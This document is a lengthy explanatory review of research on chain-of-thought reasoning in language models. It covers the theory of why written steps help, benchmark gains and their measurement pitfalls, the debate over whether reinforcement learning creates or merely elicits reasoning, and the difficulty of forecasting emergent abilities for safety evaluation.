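The proof that steps help shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's operations. To read a location in the machine's memory, the transformer looks back to the token it wrote when the machine last visited that location.

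The construction assumes that attention, the mechanism by which a token uses information from other tokens, averages exactly over the best matches and ignores the current token. It also requires a modified form of normalisation and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for transformers that use fixed-precision numbers. With $T$ written steps, a transformer can compute anything a circuit of $T$ gates can, because each token can record the output of one gate. Their theorem allows a different network for each input length, and the network's internal vectors grow slowly as the input gets longer.

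They also explain why a few steps add little. If a model writes only $\log_2 n$ tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there are $n$ possible texts, and a circuit could check them all in parallel.

The limits on answering in one pass are less certain than the benefits of writing out steps. Mathematicians have proved that a transformer with fixed precision cannot track five objects through arbitrarily long lists. With the slightly higher precision that Merrill and Sabharwal assume, this is true only if TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which nobody has proved. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that every problem in NC¹ can be converted into tracking five objects, so a one-pass method for the rooms would also solve every other problem in the class. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ equals even P.

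Training experiments match the theory. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, most of them named the right item about 20 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. With steps, they learned the task. To check whether the steps helped just by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate states without feeding them back into the input. These networks did much worse, so the benefit came largely from reusing the results. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) found that a single layer of an older kind of network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next, could learn the task.

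These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked what a transformer can learn from short problems and then apply to longer ones. In their idealised model of learning, with a fixed vocabulary, writing out steps did not extend the range of such problems beyond TC⁰. The obstacles were copying long strings and finding the latest of several entries about the same item. Giving each memory location its own label and recording each change of value could overcome both, so the benefit of writing out steps depends partly on their format.

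### From worked examples to a single sentence

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight worked solutions in the prompt before each question. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, but the gains on single-step problems were very small or negative.

They also tested two other explanations for the improvement. In one version, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra tokens but no intermediate results. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than answering directly. The theory explains why the dots didn't help, since a dot carries no result back to the first layer.

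A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were not necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer greatly improved scores on arithmetic and logic. The models could already write useful steps, and the added sentence only prompted them to do so.

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. A simple calculation shows why such a threshold appears and why it can move. If a solution has $k$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $r$, writing helps when

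$$r^k > d$$

where $d$ is its accuracy when it answers directly. With five steps and a direct accuracy of 15 percent, $r$ must be above 0.68. Anything that makes single steps more reliable can bring a smaller model over this line, including better data and training on written solutions.

Even in 2022, writing out the steps helped a far smaller fine-tuned model in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* add numbers. By 2024, ordinary small models had passed the threshold on word problems too. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) found that written steps raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 60 points, and attributed the lower threshold to training after pretraining.

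### Accuracy and thinking time

Models prompted to write out their steps usually wrote a few sentences. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write much longer chains of thought. In a chart from its 2024 announcement, o1's accuracy on AIME problems rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used for thinking, so each doubling of compute added a similar number of percentage points.

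A smooth curve like this can appear even if the model solves each problem only once the token limit reaches a sharp threshold. Suppose a test has 100 problems, split evenly into five groups that need 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens of working. Each doubling of the limit from 500 to 8,000 then adds 20 points to the score.

Some of Lee's results show such thresholds. Nemotron-3-Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on every list of 1,000 swaps and never gave an answer. Lee also tested Opus 5.5 on 30 long problems from StateBench, a set of state-tracking problems from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). In these problems, variables change through updates such as "x = x + 5". Opus 5.5 finished 17 of them within its limit of 16,384 tokens and got all 17 right, but it ran out of tokens on the other 13, which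 counted as wrong.

More reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-6 Sol solved only one of the same 30 problems, even though it ran out of tokens on just two. With four times the token limit and high reasoning effort, it solved four. In Jiang and Zhai's test, high effort helped GPT-5.4 with the original questions about the longest lines of people, but not with the reworded ones. Extra steps help only if the model has a working method and follows it reliably.

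### Where steps help and where they hurt

Kurtulush measured how writing out steps affected the scores of three models from 2024. Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. ARC is a multiple-choice science test. Each cell gives the score without written steps, then the score with them, in percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
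|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23 → 91 | 14 → 74 | 40 → 94 |
| MATH | 17 → 84 | 5 → 63 | 32 → 87 |
| MMLU | 74 → 79 | 69 → 71 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC | 91 → 91 | 82 → 86 | 95 → 95 |
| HumanEval | 74 → 46 | 52 → 61 | 62 → 85 |

Writing out the steps produces large gains only in mathematics, and the gains are larger on questions that need more calculations. When Qwen2.5-32B answered GSM8K questions directly, its accuracy was 54 percent on those that needed one calculation and 18 percent on those that needed four to six. With written steps, its accuracy rose to 98 and 92 percent. Written steps still added 60 to 65 points when the questions had new names and numbers, so recalled answers can't explain the difference.

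MMLU and ARC results are harder to interpret because most of the questions may need only recall, or the models may have seen them in training. Kurtulush has no explanation for the smallest model's 29-point loss on HumanEval. A program is itself a series of steps, so this test compared writing code immediately with explaining it first.

### Models that never write

Some recent products make decisions without writing any text. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, reads a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option after a single pass, in about 0.2 seconds. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 738 practical decisions, such as applying a company policy, and used Qwen3.8-27B to estimate how much reasoning each one needed. Jev was right on 97.5 percent of the 646 decisions that Qwen could make in one pass, and on 74 percent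 of the other 92. Its accuracy fell from 99 percent when Qwen needed fewer than 250 thinking tokens to 50 percent when Qwen needed more than 4,000.

A second test used logs of people joining and leaving projects. Jev could always report what happened on a given day, but after 16 changes it named a person's current projects correctly only 53 to 80 percent of the time. It made no mistakes when the researchers removed the entries about other people, so the number of steps was not the cause. This task is also easier than the five rooms, since only the last entry for each project matters. Written steps may therefore also help by separating the relevant facts from similar ones.

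Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model trained to reason is better at deciding in one pass. At each of two sizes, they built two versions of Kev, an open imitation of Jev, one from a base model and one from a model already trained to think before it answers. On the practical decisions, the versions with 4 billion parameters scored 87.2 and 87.4 percent, and those with 9 billion both scored 90.1. On the logs, the versions built from the reasoning model did worse. At these sizes, what the models had learned about reasoning helped only when they could write out their steps. However, the training that turned them into deciders may have erased some of what they had learned.

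### Models that reason when told not to

Measuring what written steps add requires knowing how well the model does without them. Most testers ask for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the models from reasoning anyway.

They tested 29 open models in two ways. The first was to ask for only the final answer. The second was to write the opening of the answer themselves and stop the model after at most 16 more tokens. With the first method, 43 percent of the answers on GSM8K ran longer than 16 tokens, and most of these contained a step of reasoning. A third of the answers were still that long even under a strict ban on showing any working.

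This can hide most of the benefit. On MATH problems, written steps raised the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. If long answers are as good as a chain of thought and short ones are as good as forced answers, then

$$\text{measured gain} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{gain over forced answers}$$

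where $w$ is the share of long answers. For Qwen4-Max, $w$ was 0.79, which predicts a gain of 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

The distortion also changes comparisons between models. In about a fifth of all pairs, switching from requested to forced answers reversed which model gained more from writing out the steps. The distortion also affects the 2022 claim that larger models benefit more. On MATH problems, this was true in seven of eight model families with requested answers but in only four with forced ones. On a set of logic and language tasks, it was true in six families with requested answers and eight with forced ones.

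Forced answers are an imperfect baseline too, because starting a model's reply for it can change how it answers. Kurtulush's strict limits largely protect most of the gains in the table above from this problem, but not those on HumanEval. The problem is getting worse with the newest models, as the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Luna still wrote a median of 3,431 reasoning tokens per list of 1,000 swaps at its lowest setting.

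A model can therefore lack an ability in one mode of use and have it in another. Qwen3.8-27B rarely combines two rearrangements when it answers at once, but it reliably combines 32 when it writes out the steps. A developer who tests only short answers could miss a dangerous ability that appears when a user allows more thinking. An ability that needs written steps does leave text that an observer can inspect, but the text may not reflect the model's actual reasoning, and better pretraining lets models do more without writing.

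## Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning or brings it out

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that a base model had learned from rewards alone to write long chains of thought. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and showed it no worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. A prompt told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Programs rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags, but did not score the content of the reasoning.

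The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME from 15.6 to 71 percent during training. The version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 gives a final score of 77.9 percent. The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. In one response, it stopped partway through a solution to point out an "aha moment".

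DeepSeek presented this as evidence that a model can develop reasoning strategies that nobody taught it. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found backtracking and self-checking in base models before any reward training. One of them, by Liu and colleagues, found "aha moments" in DeepSeek-V3-Base itself. The growing length of the responses is also weak evidence of better reasoning, because the usual training method often gives longer responses disproportionate credit (Tang, Cao and colleagues, *Ring-Zero*, 2026).

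The rewards made the model far more accurate. Researchers dispute whether it can now find solutions that it could not have found before, or finds the same solutions more often.

### Two problems and 64 attempts

Most studies of this question use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, where k is usually between 64 and 256. Training brings out an ability if the model succeeds more often on problems it could already solve at least once in that many attempts. It creates an ability if the model learns to solve problems it used to fail every time.

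Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, write the expected score on a set of $N$ problems as

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that a single attempt at problem $i$ succeeds. Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves problem A in 20 percent of attempts and problem B in 5 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B.

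| Attempts allowed | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 59% | 19% | 39% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 56% | 77% | 50% |
| 64 | 100% | 96% | 98% | 50% |

The trained model does much better when a user asks once. From six attempts onwards, the base model scores higher because it eventually solves both problems. In this example, training brought out the ability to solve A, removed the ability to solve B and created no new ability.

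### Solutions the base model already had

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this crossing of the curves in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Yue's group concluded that current methods make a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently but do not expand the set of problems it can solve.

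Later studies reproduced the main result. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary reinforcement learning to five models and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. On average, pass@256 fell by half a point. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with the base model on 120 AIME problems. The trained model led by 8 to 10 points for any number of attempts up to 64, but at 256 attempts it solved 61.4 percent and the base model 61.6 percent.

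In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at the individual problems that training appeared to fix. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics got wrong when it chose the most probable token at every step, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the base model. It solved all 29 at least once, and its average success rate per attempt was 23.5 percent.

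This is good evidence about those 29 problems but weak evidence about hard ones, because a model that already gets a grade-school question right in almost a quarter of attempts has little left to discover about how to solve it.

Some of the apparent gain in short training runs comes from learning the expected answer format rather than from better reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues marked the answers of another small Qwen model in two ways. Accuracy rose from 5 to 17.5 percent when answers had to appear in the expected format, but only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent when correct answers in any format counted. Training for another 2,000 steps raised accuracy in any format to about 41 percent, so longer training did improve the reasoning too.

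Worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's score on the easy problems of GSM8K from 40 to 75 percent, close to the 76 percent it reached with reinforcement learning. On the harder problems of MATH-500, examples produced only about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. Du, Tang and colleagues also cite a study by Shao and colleagues in which even rewards unrelated to correctness improved accuracy. Such rewards contain no information about how to solve a problem, so the improvement must have come from something the model had already learned.

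### A few hundred borrowed words

If training only brings out what the base model already has, a small change to the base model's output might be enough to match the trained model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling each token from the base model, except where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, in which case they used the trained model's choice.

The trained model supplied about 4 percent of the tokens, and pass@1 on the AIME problems rose from 10 to 18.4 percent. The trained model alone scored 19.3 percent, so these tokens recovered about 90 percent of its advantage over the base model. The first word had a surprisingly large effect. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model begin that way, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2 percent.

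Other shortcuts failed. Rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, lowered accuracy to 4.5 percent. Three quarters of the useful insertions were ordinary changes of wording, and how much they helped depended on where they were inserted. When the researchers used the base model's most probable token at the same places, after the same opening, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent.

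Zhang's group also tested the simplest version of the view that training brings reasoning out, in which training makes likely solutions more likely across the board. They sampled whole solutions from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which favours likely solutions without any training. In three pairs of models, this recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

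The trained model therefore learned something more specific than confidence. Responses average 6,200 tokens, so four percent is about 250 tokens per response, each of which changes what the base model writes next. The base model could continue well from those choices, which suggests that it had most of the skills involved, but it did not reliably make the choices by itself.

### Problems that no attempt had solved

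The strongest evidence that training can create an ability comes from tasks on which the starting model never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts such tasks from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured marks. The model must write a program that reads and removes marks from the front of the tape, adds marks to the end, and sends the robot to the right exit. In one family of tasks, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model could not have seen it in pretraining.

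Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test tasks in 128 attempts at each, which makes 12,800 failures. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, because there were no successes to reward. The researchers got around this in stages:

1. They first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. After about 100 steps this stopped helping, and almost no programs passed every test.
2. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent did.
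3. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved all 100 test tasks.

Lucky guesses cannot explain a perfect score, and the training probably did not just bring out a rare skill the model already had. If the starting model had succeeded an average of even once in every 4,000 attempts, the researchers should have seen about three successes. A weaker interpretation is still possible. The first stage gave the model information that an all-or-nothing reward does not, and the test tasks came from the same family as the training tasks, so the model may have learned one general recipe. The same method failed completely on a harder family of tasks.

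Sun's group also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on moving containers and gravity separately, for example, it could often handle both at once. On several such combinations, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 percent. The rate stayed near zero on tasks that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding special starting conditions that make the motion repeat.

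Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can learn to combine skills in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a model a set of invented functions that transform strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying one function to the output of another. The model then handled longer combinations than any in training. Rewarding a model for applying single functions did not have this effect.

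*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, argues that long reinforcement learning can create reasoning abilities the starting model lacked. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of task. Sun and colleagues say the gains beyond the starting model's limits came from two-dimensional letter puzzles, on which that model had done poorly. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, so the result does not show what rewards can add to a base model.

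### How better steps become a new ability

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sides' evidence. As with the word problem that needs five skills, gains on single steps multiply. A model that gets each of five steps right 30 percent of the time solves the whole problem in 0.24 percent of attempts, and has a 73 percent chance of failing all 128 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70 percent, the model solves the whole problem 17 percent of the time. A tester would then see the model solve a problem it had never solved before, even though training improved steps it could already do some of the time.

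The experiments used four invented systems of algebra. One resembles a cipher machine with three rotors. Each letter stands for a number from 0 (A) to 25 (Z), and the numbers on each rotor are added separately, starting again from 0 after 25. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The models were trained only on single operations like this one, then tested on problems with two to five operations in a row.

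Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6 percent in at least one attempt in eight, and they solved these about 60 percent of the time on average. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations that they had previously done well.

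Wang and colleagues count the newly solved problems as new abilities. But the figures in their own example imply that the starting model would almost certainly have solved the five-step problem at least once in 2,000 attempts. In this case, whether training created the ability or brought it out depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

Single steps were enough in Wang's experiment but not in Yuan's. This may be because Wang's models already knew how to carry one result into the next operation, while Yuan's model had to learn this for its invented functions.

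### What pass@k can get wrong

A high pass@k may include lucky guesses. AIME problems have only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would score 23 percent at pass@256. Base models may benefit slightly more from luck than trained models, because their answers vary more. In Zhang's tests, 16 responses from the base model contained 9.4 different final answers on average, compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

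Researchers can limit the effect of lucky guesses. Wang's group counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt in eight succeeded. Yue's group read the chains of thought behind rare successes on hard problems and found valid reasoning in most of them. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed when the answer is a program that must pass many tests.

A score of zero is just as hard to interpret. After 128 failures on one problem, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the sampling software can pick any token, a model has some chance of producing every possible solution. With unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem, so no training could count as creating an ability. The distinction between creating an ability and bringing it out is therefore useful only for a realistic number of attempts.

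A fall in pass@k does not always mean that the model has lost knowledge. Zhang's mixture of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, about six points more than either model alone, although its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. The trained model's choices helped on more problems than it solved alone. Its responses may have been too similar, since its 16 attempts at a problem had only 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

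The hardest problem to fix is what the starting model has already learned. Most of the models that Wang and Sun started from had already gone through instruction training. Even a true base model's pretraining data may include long chains of thought, since the web now contains many written by other models. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that traced openings such as "Alright" in Qwen3 to its training data. If that study is right, reinforcement learning on Qwen3 partly brings back a style of reasoning that the model learned by imitation. The same doubt applies to any recent reasoning model, including Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, unless its developer kept such text out of pretraining.

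### Chess models from pretraining to rewards

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using chess, where they controlled all the training data. They trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games. Each move took four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. The pretraining data contained moves but no reasoning.

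The researchers then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with a chain of thought made entirely of moves. Each chain listed several ways the game might continue, sampled from a pretrained model, and ended with the best one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on other puzzles, giving the model a reward of 1 if it found every move in the solution and 0 otherwise.

For four model sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters, they began the later stages at different points in pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. They found that one formula described the results:

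$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

- $R$ is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt.
- $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in FLOPs.
- $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens.
- $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, measured on human games that the model has not seen.
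- $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of compute, 10²⁰ FLOPs.
- $f$ gives the score expected at that reference amount, and it rises as the loss falls.
- $g$ gives the increase in the score for every tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

For an invented model with $f = 0.40$ and $g = 0.06$, the formula predicts a score of 40 percent with 10²⁰ FLOPs of reinforcement learning and 34 percent with 10¹⁹. Shen and colleagues fitted the two functions as

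$$f(L) = a + b\,e^{-cL}, \qquad g(N,T) = p + q\log_{10} T + r\log_{10} N$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$, $p$, $q$ and $r$ are constants. Pretraining therefore affects the result in two ways. A lower loss raises the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning, and more pretraining tokens make the score rise faster as reinforcement learning continues. Ten times as many tokens added about 1.7 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Model size had a smaller effect.

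Scores after reinforcement learning closely tracked pretraining loss. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the rank correlation between the two had a magnitude of 0.93 after 10¹⁶ FLOPs of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after 10²⁰. A magnitude of 1 would mean that loss and score rank the models in exactly the same order. The magnitude was already 0.92 before reinforcement learning began, so the rewards raised the scores while largely keeping the order that pretraining had set.

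The formula's typical error was about 2 points when the researchers predicted each run from all the others, and nearly 5 points when they predicted the runs of the largest of the four sizes from the rest. The formula also can't hold everywhere, because scores stop at 100 percent. It describes the middle of an S-shaped curve and fails on easy puzzles that the stronger models already solve almost every time.

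This law does not settle whether rewards create reasoning, because a model with a lower loss might have more hidden ability to bring out or might be better prepared to learn something new. Pass@16 is more informative. For the larger models, it hardly changed during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly, while more pretraining continued to raise it. Yue's group found the same pattern.

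### Easy and hard puzzles

In chess, the researchers could also see how training changed the probability of each legal move. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. Two other changes were more common on hard puzzles. Sometimes a correct move with a probability below 5 percent rose into the model's top three. In other cases, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the model became more confident in a wrong one.

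Shen and colleagues call the first of these changes "tail discovery", but by the pass@k definition much of it would count as bringing reasoning out rather than creating it. A move with a 4 percent chance of appearing in each attempt has a 93 percent chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts. The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model, so a move that was rare there might have been more common in the pretrained model.

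Rare moves matter more in longer solutions. If a puzzle needs three moves and each has a probability of 4 percent, the model finds the whole solution about once in 16,000 attempts. If such moves become common, perhaps through practice on other puzzles, the model can regularly find a solution that it would otherwise almost never produce. The chess models came to consider more alternatives in their chains of thought, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

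On hard puzzles, the model gains some solutions and loses others, and neither change is visible in the average. This helps explain why pass@1 can rise while pass@16 stays flat.

Shen's group repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using 14 checkpoints trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. As before, lower loss predicted higher scores after reinforcement learning, and longer pretraining made scores rise faster. They did not repeat the analysis of individual moves, so the finding about rare moves applies only to chess.

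### A trillion parameters

Results from small models may not apply to large ones, because large models have more knowledge for reinforcement learning to draw on. Tang's group, from Ant Group and several Chinese universities, trained Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, a model with a trillion parameters. Like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It learned more from each example and reached higher scores than a model with 104 billion parameters.

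Tang and colleagues describe two phases. In the first, which they call discovery, the model became able to solve a wider range of problems. In the second and longer phase, sharpening, it became more reliable within that range. If this holds generally, researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on when they test it.

The order of the phases may depend on the method. Tang's group designed the first stage to strengthen reasoning tokens that had very low probabilities in the base model. They also summed the training signal over all tokens, so longer correct answers counted for more. The answers became so long and repetitive that the group had to retrain the base model on shortened versions of its own correct solutions before continuing. In the small model that Du, Tang and colleagues studied, by contrast, the format changed first and reasoning improved slowly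 afterwards.

Tang's group also describes the discovery phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which is close to what others mean by bringing out an ability. The result is most useful as evidence about timing, and it comes from mathematics and a single family of models.

### How early in pretraining rewards work

If reinforcement learning can only bring out what pretraining has put in, it should do little for a model that has barely begun pretraining. Bansal and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model with 1 billion parameters in *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*. They pretrained it on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from high-quality mathematical text, and saved copies along the way. They gave each copy either reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on written solutions, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

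Reinforcement learning raised a 1-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent after the model had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would get 20 billion. However, 18 percent was the best result from four runs with different random seeds, and some seeds brought no improvement. Training rewards were nearly identical in good and bad runs, so the models in the bad runs may have learned superficial patterns that worked only on the training questions.

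The results became stable from about 10 billion tokens. After that point, reinforcement learning alone did better on the first attempt than fine-tuning alone and about as well as both together, although it used no written solutions. On the harder problems of MATH, reinforcement learning alone added 5 to 10 points at every stage but always scored below the methods that used written solutions.

The effect of reinforcement learning on pass@k depended on whether the researchers had fine-tuned the model first. When they had, pass@32 on GSM8K rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the same pretrained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving it less to discover during reinforcement learning.

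These results and Shen's finding that starting reinforcement learning too early gave limited gains can both hold. Bansal's group asked whether early rewards help at all, while Shen's group looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute. Early rewards can help, but less than using the same compute for more pretraining. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with total compute, from 5 to 32 percent for the model with 20 million parameters.

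Bansal's group also pretrained on data that included a lot of mathematics. The June 2026 version of *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that targeted pretraining data mattered more than model size, and that the base model's performance predicted how well reinforcement learning would work. Starting reinforcement learning early therefore depends on the model having already read text that shows the right kind of reasoning step.

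### When each view holds

Reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities when the starting model already succeeds sometimes, the reward is all or nothing, and training is short or follows fine-tuning on similar problems. Most of the studies that support Yue's view meet several of these conditions. The gain also depends on how much room the model has to improve. Du, Tang and colleagues found that reasoning improved little in mathematics models that had already received further training, but improved by 10 to 15 points in the corresponding base model.

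A model is more likely to gain new abilities when something helps it make initial progress on problems it cannot solve. In Manufactoria, partial credit did this, and so did practice on some related tasks. Learning to recognise patterns of colours prepared the model to find a given sequence, but equally difficult practice at reading the colours as numbers did not.

Help from a stronger model may also give reinforcement learning a starting point on hard problems. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems and fine-tuned a model on a teacher's solutions to them before continuing with reinforcement learning. The model needed slightly more than 32 attempts to solve ten of these problems, and the other ten were just beyond what it could solve in 256. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. Cai and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning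 can go beyond the base model, but part of the gain came from the teacher.

In the clearest cases, models learned to combine steps they could already do, or to use them more reliably. That can still be a large change, because most hard problems consist of many such steps. There is much less evidence that rewards can teach a model a kind of step it lacks altogether, and Sun's model failed on the tasks that seemed to need one.

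Few of these experiments involve models near the current frontier. OpenAI's o3 scored far above GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss, which suggests that later training can add a great deal. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that gain the base model could already achieve with repeated sampling, because they don't have its pass@k curves.

Before reinforcement learning, developers can sample many attempts from a model to check whether training might bring out a dangerous ability. This would have given no warning in Manufactoria, where the starting model failed 12,800 times on tasks that it later mastered. Partial scores would have been more informative, because its programs passed some of the tests for each task. But partial scores also rose on the harder family, which the model never learned to solve, so they can only indicate where an ability might appear. Developers therefore need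 to repeat this sampling during reinforcement learning, especially when they reward partial progress.

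## Predicting abilities before they appear

Developers can prepare for a dangerous ability only if they predict it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) argued that they often won't, because a large model's loss is predictable but its particular skills are not, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

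### The argument from surprise

Their concern about safety amounts to a short argument:

1. Some abilities appear without warning in the usual measurements.
2. Developers fit a model's safeguards to the abilities they have measured.
3. Developers can therefore deploy a model with safeguards that do not fit what it can do.

GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is part of the evidence that abilities can appear suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues also cite Google models that write programs. A hundredfold increase in the models' size brought very small gains, but then doubling it from 68 to 138 billion parameters raised the share of working programs from 6 to 13 percent. All-or-nothing scoring and lucky training runs may explain part of such jumps, but a developer who relied on the usual scores would still have been surprised.

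Some safeguards, such as limiting who can use a model, also protect against abilities that nobody has tested. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic had described the model as too dangerous to release. But such limits have drawbacks, so developers look for evidence that they can do without them, and that evidence may be weak. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Some of the evidence came from a survey about use of the model, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

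The argument also has a gap, because developers depend on forecasts before training but can test the finished model before deployment. An ability that nobody forecast leads to unsuitable safeguards only if those tests miss it or developers find it too late to prepare. The argument therefore depends on how far ahead forecasts work and how much the final tests miss.

### Counting rare successes

A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test of 100 such problems.

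In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such rates by sampling answers to each question until the model succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice. If $r$ successes take $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. The model in this example needs 10,000 attempts on average for its first success. A tester has a 63 percent chance of seeing a success within 10,000 attempts and a 95 percent chance within 30,000. Hu and colleagues stopped at about 100,000 attempts, and the chance of seeing no success in that many is about 1 in 22,000.

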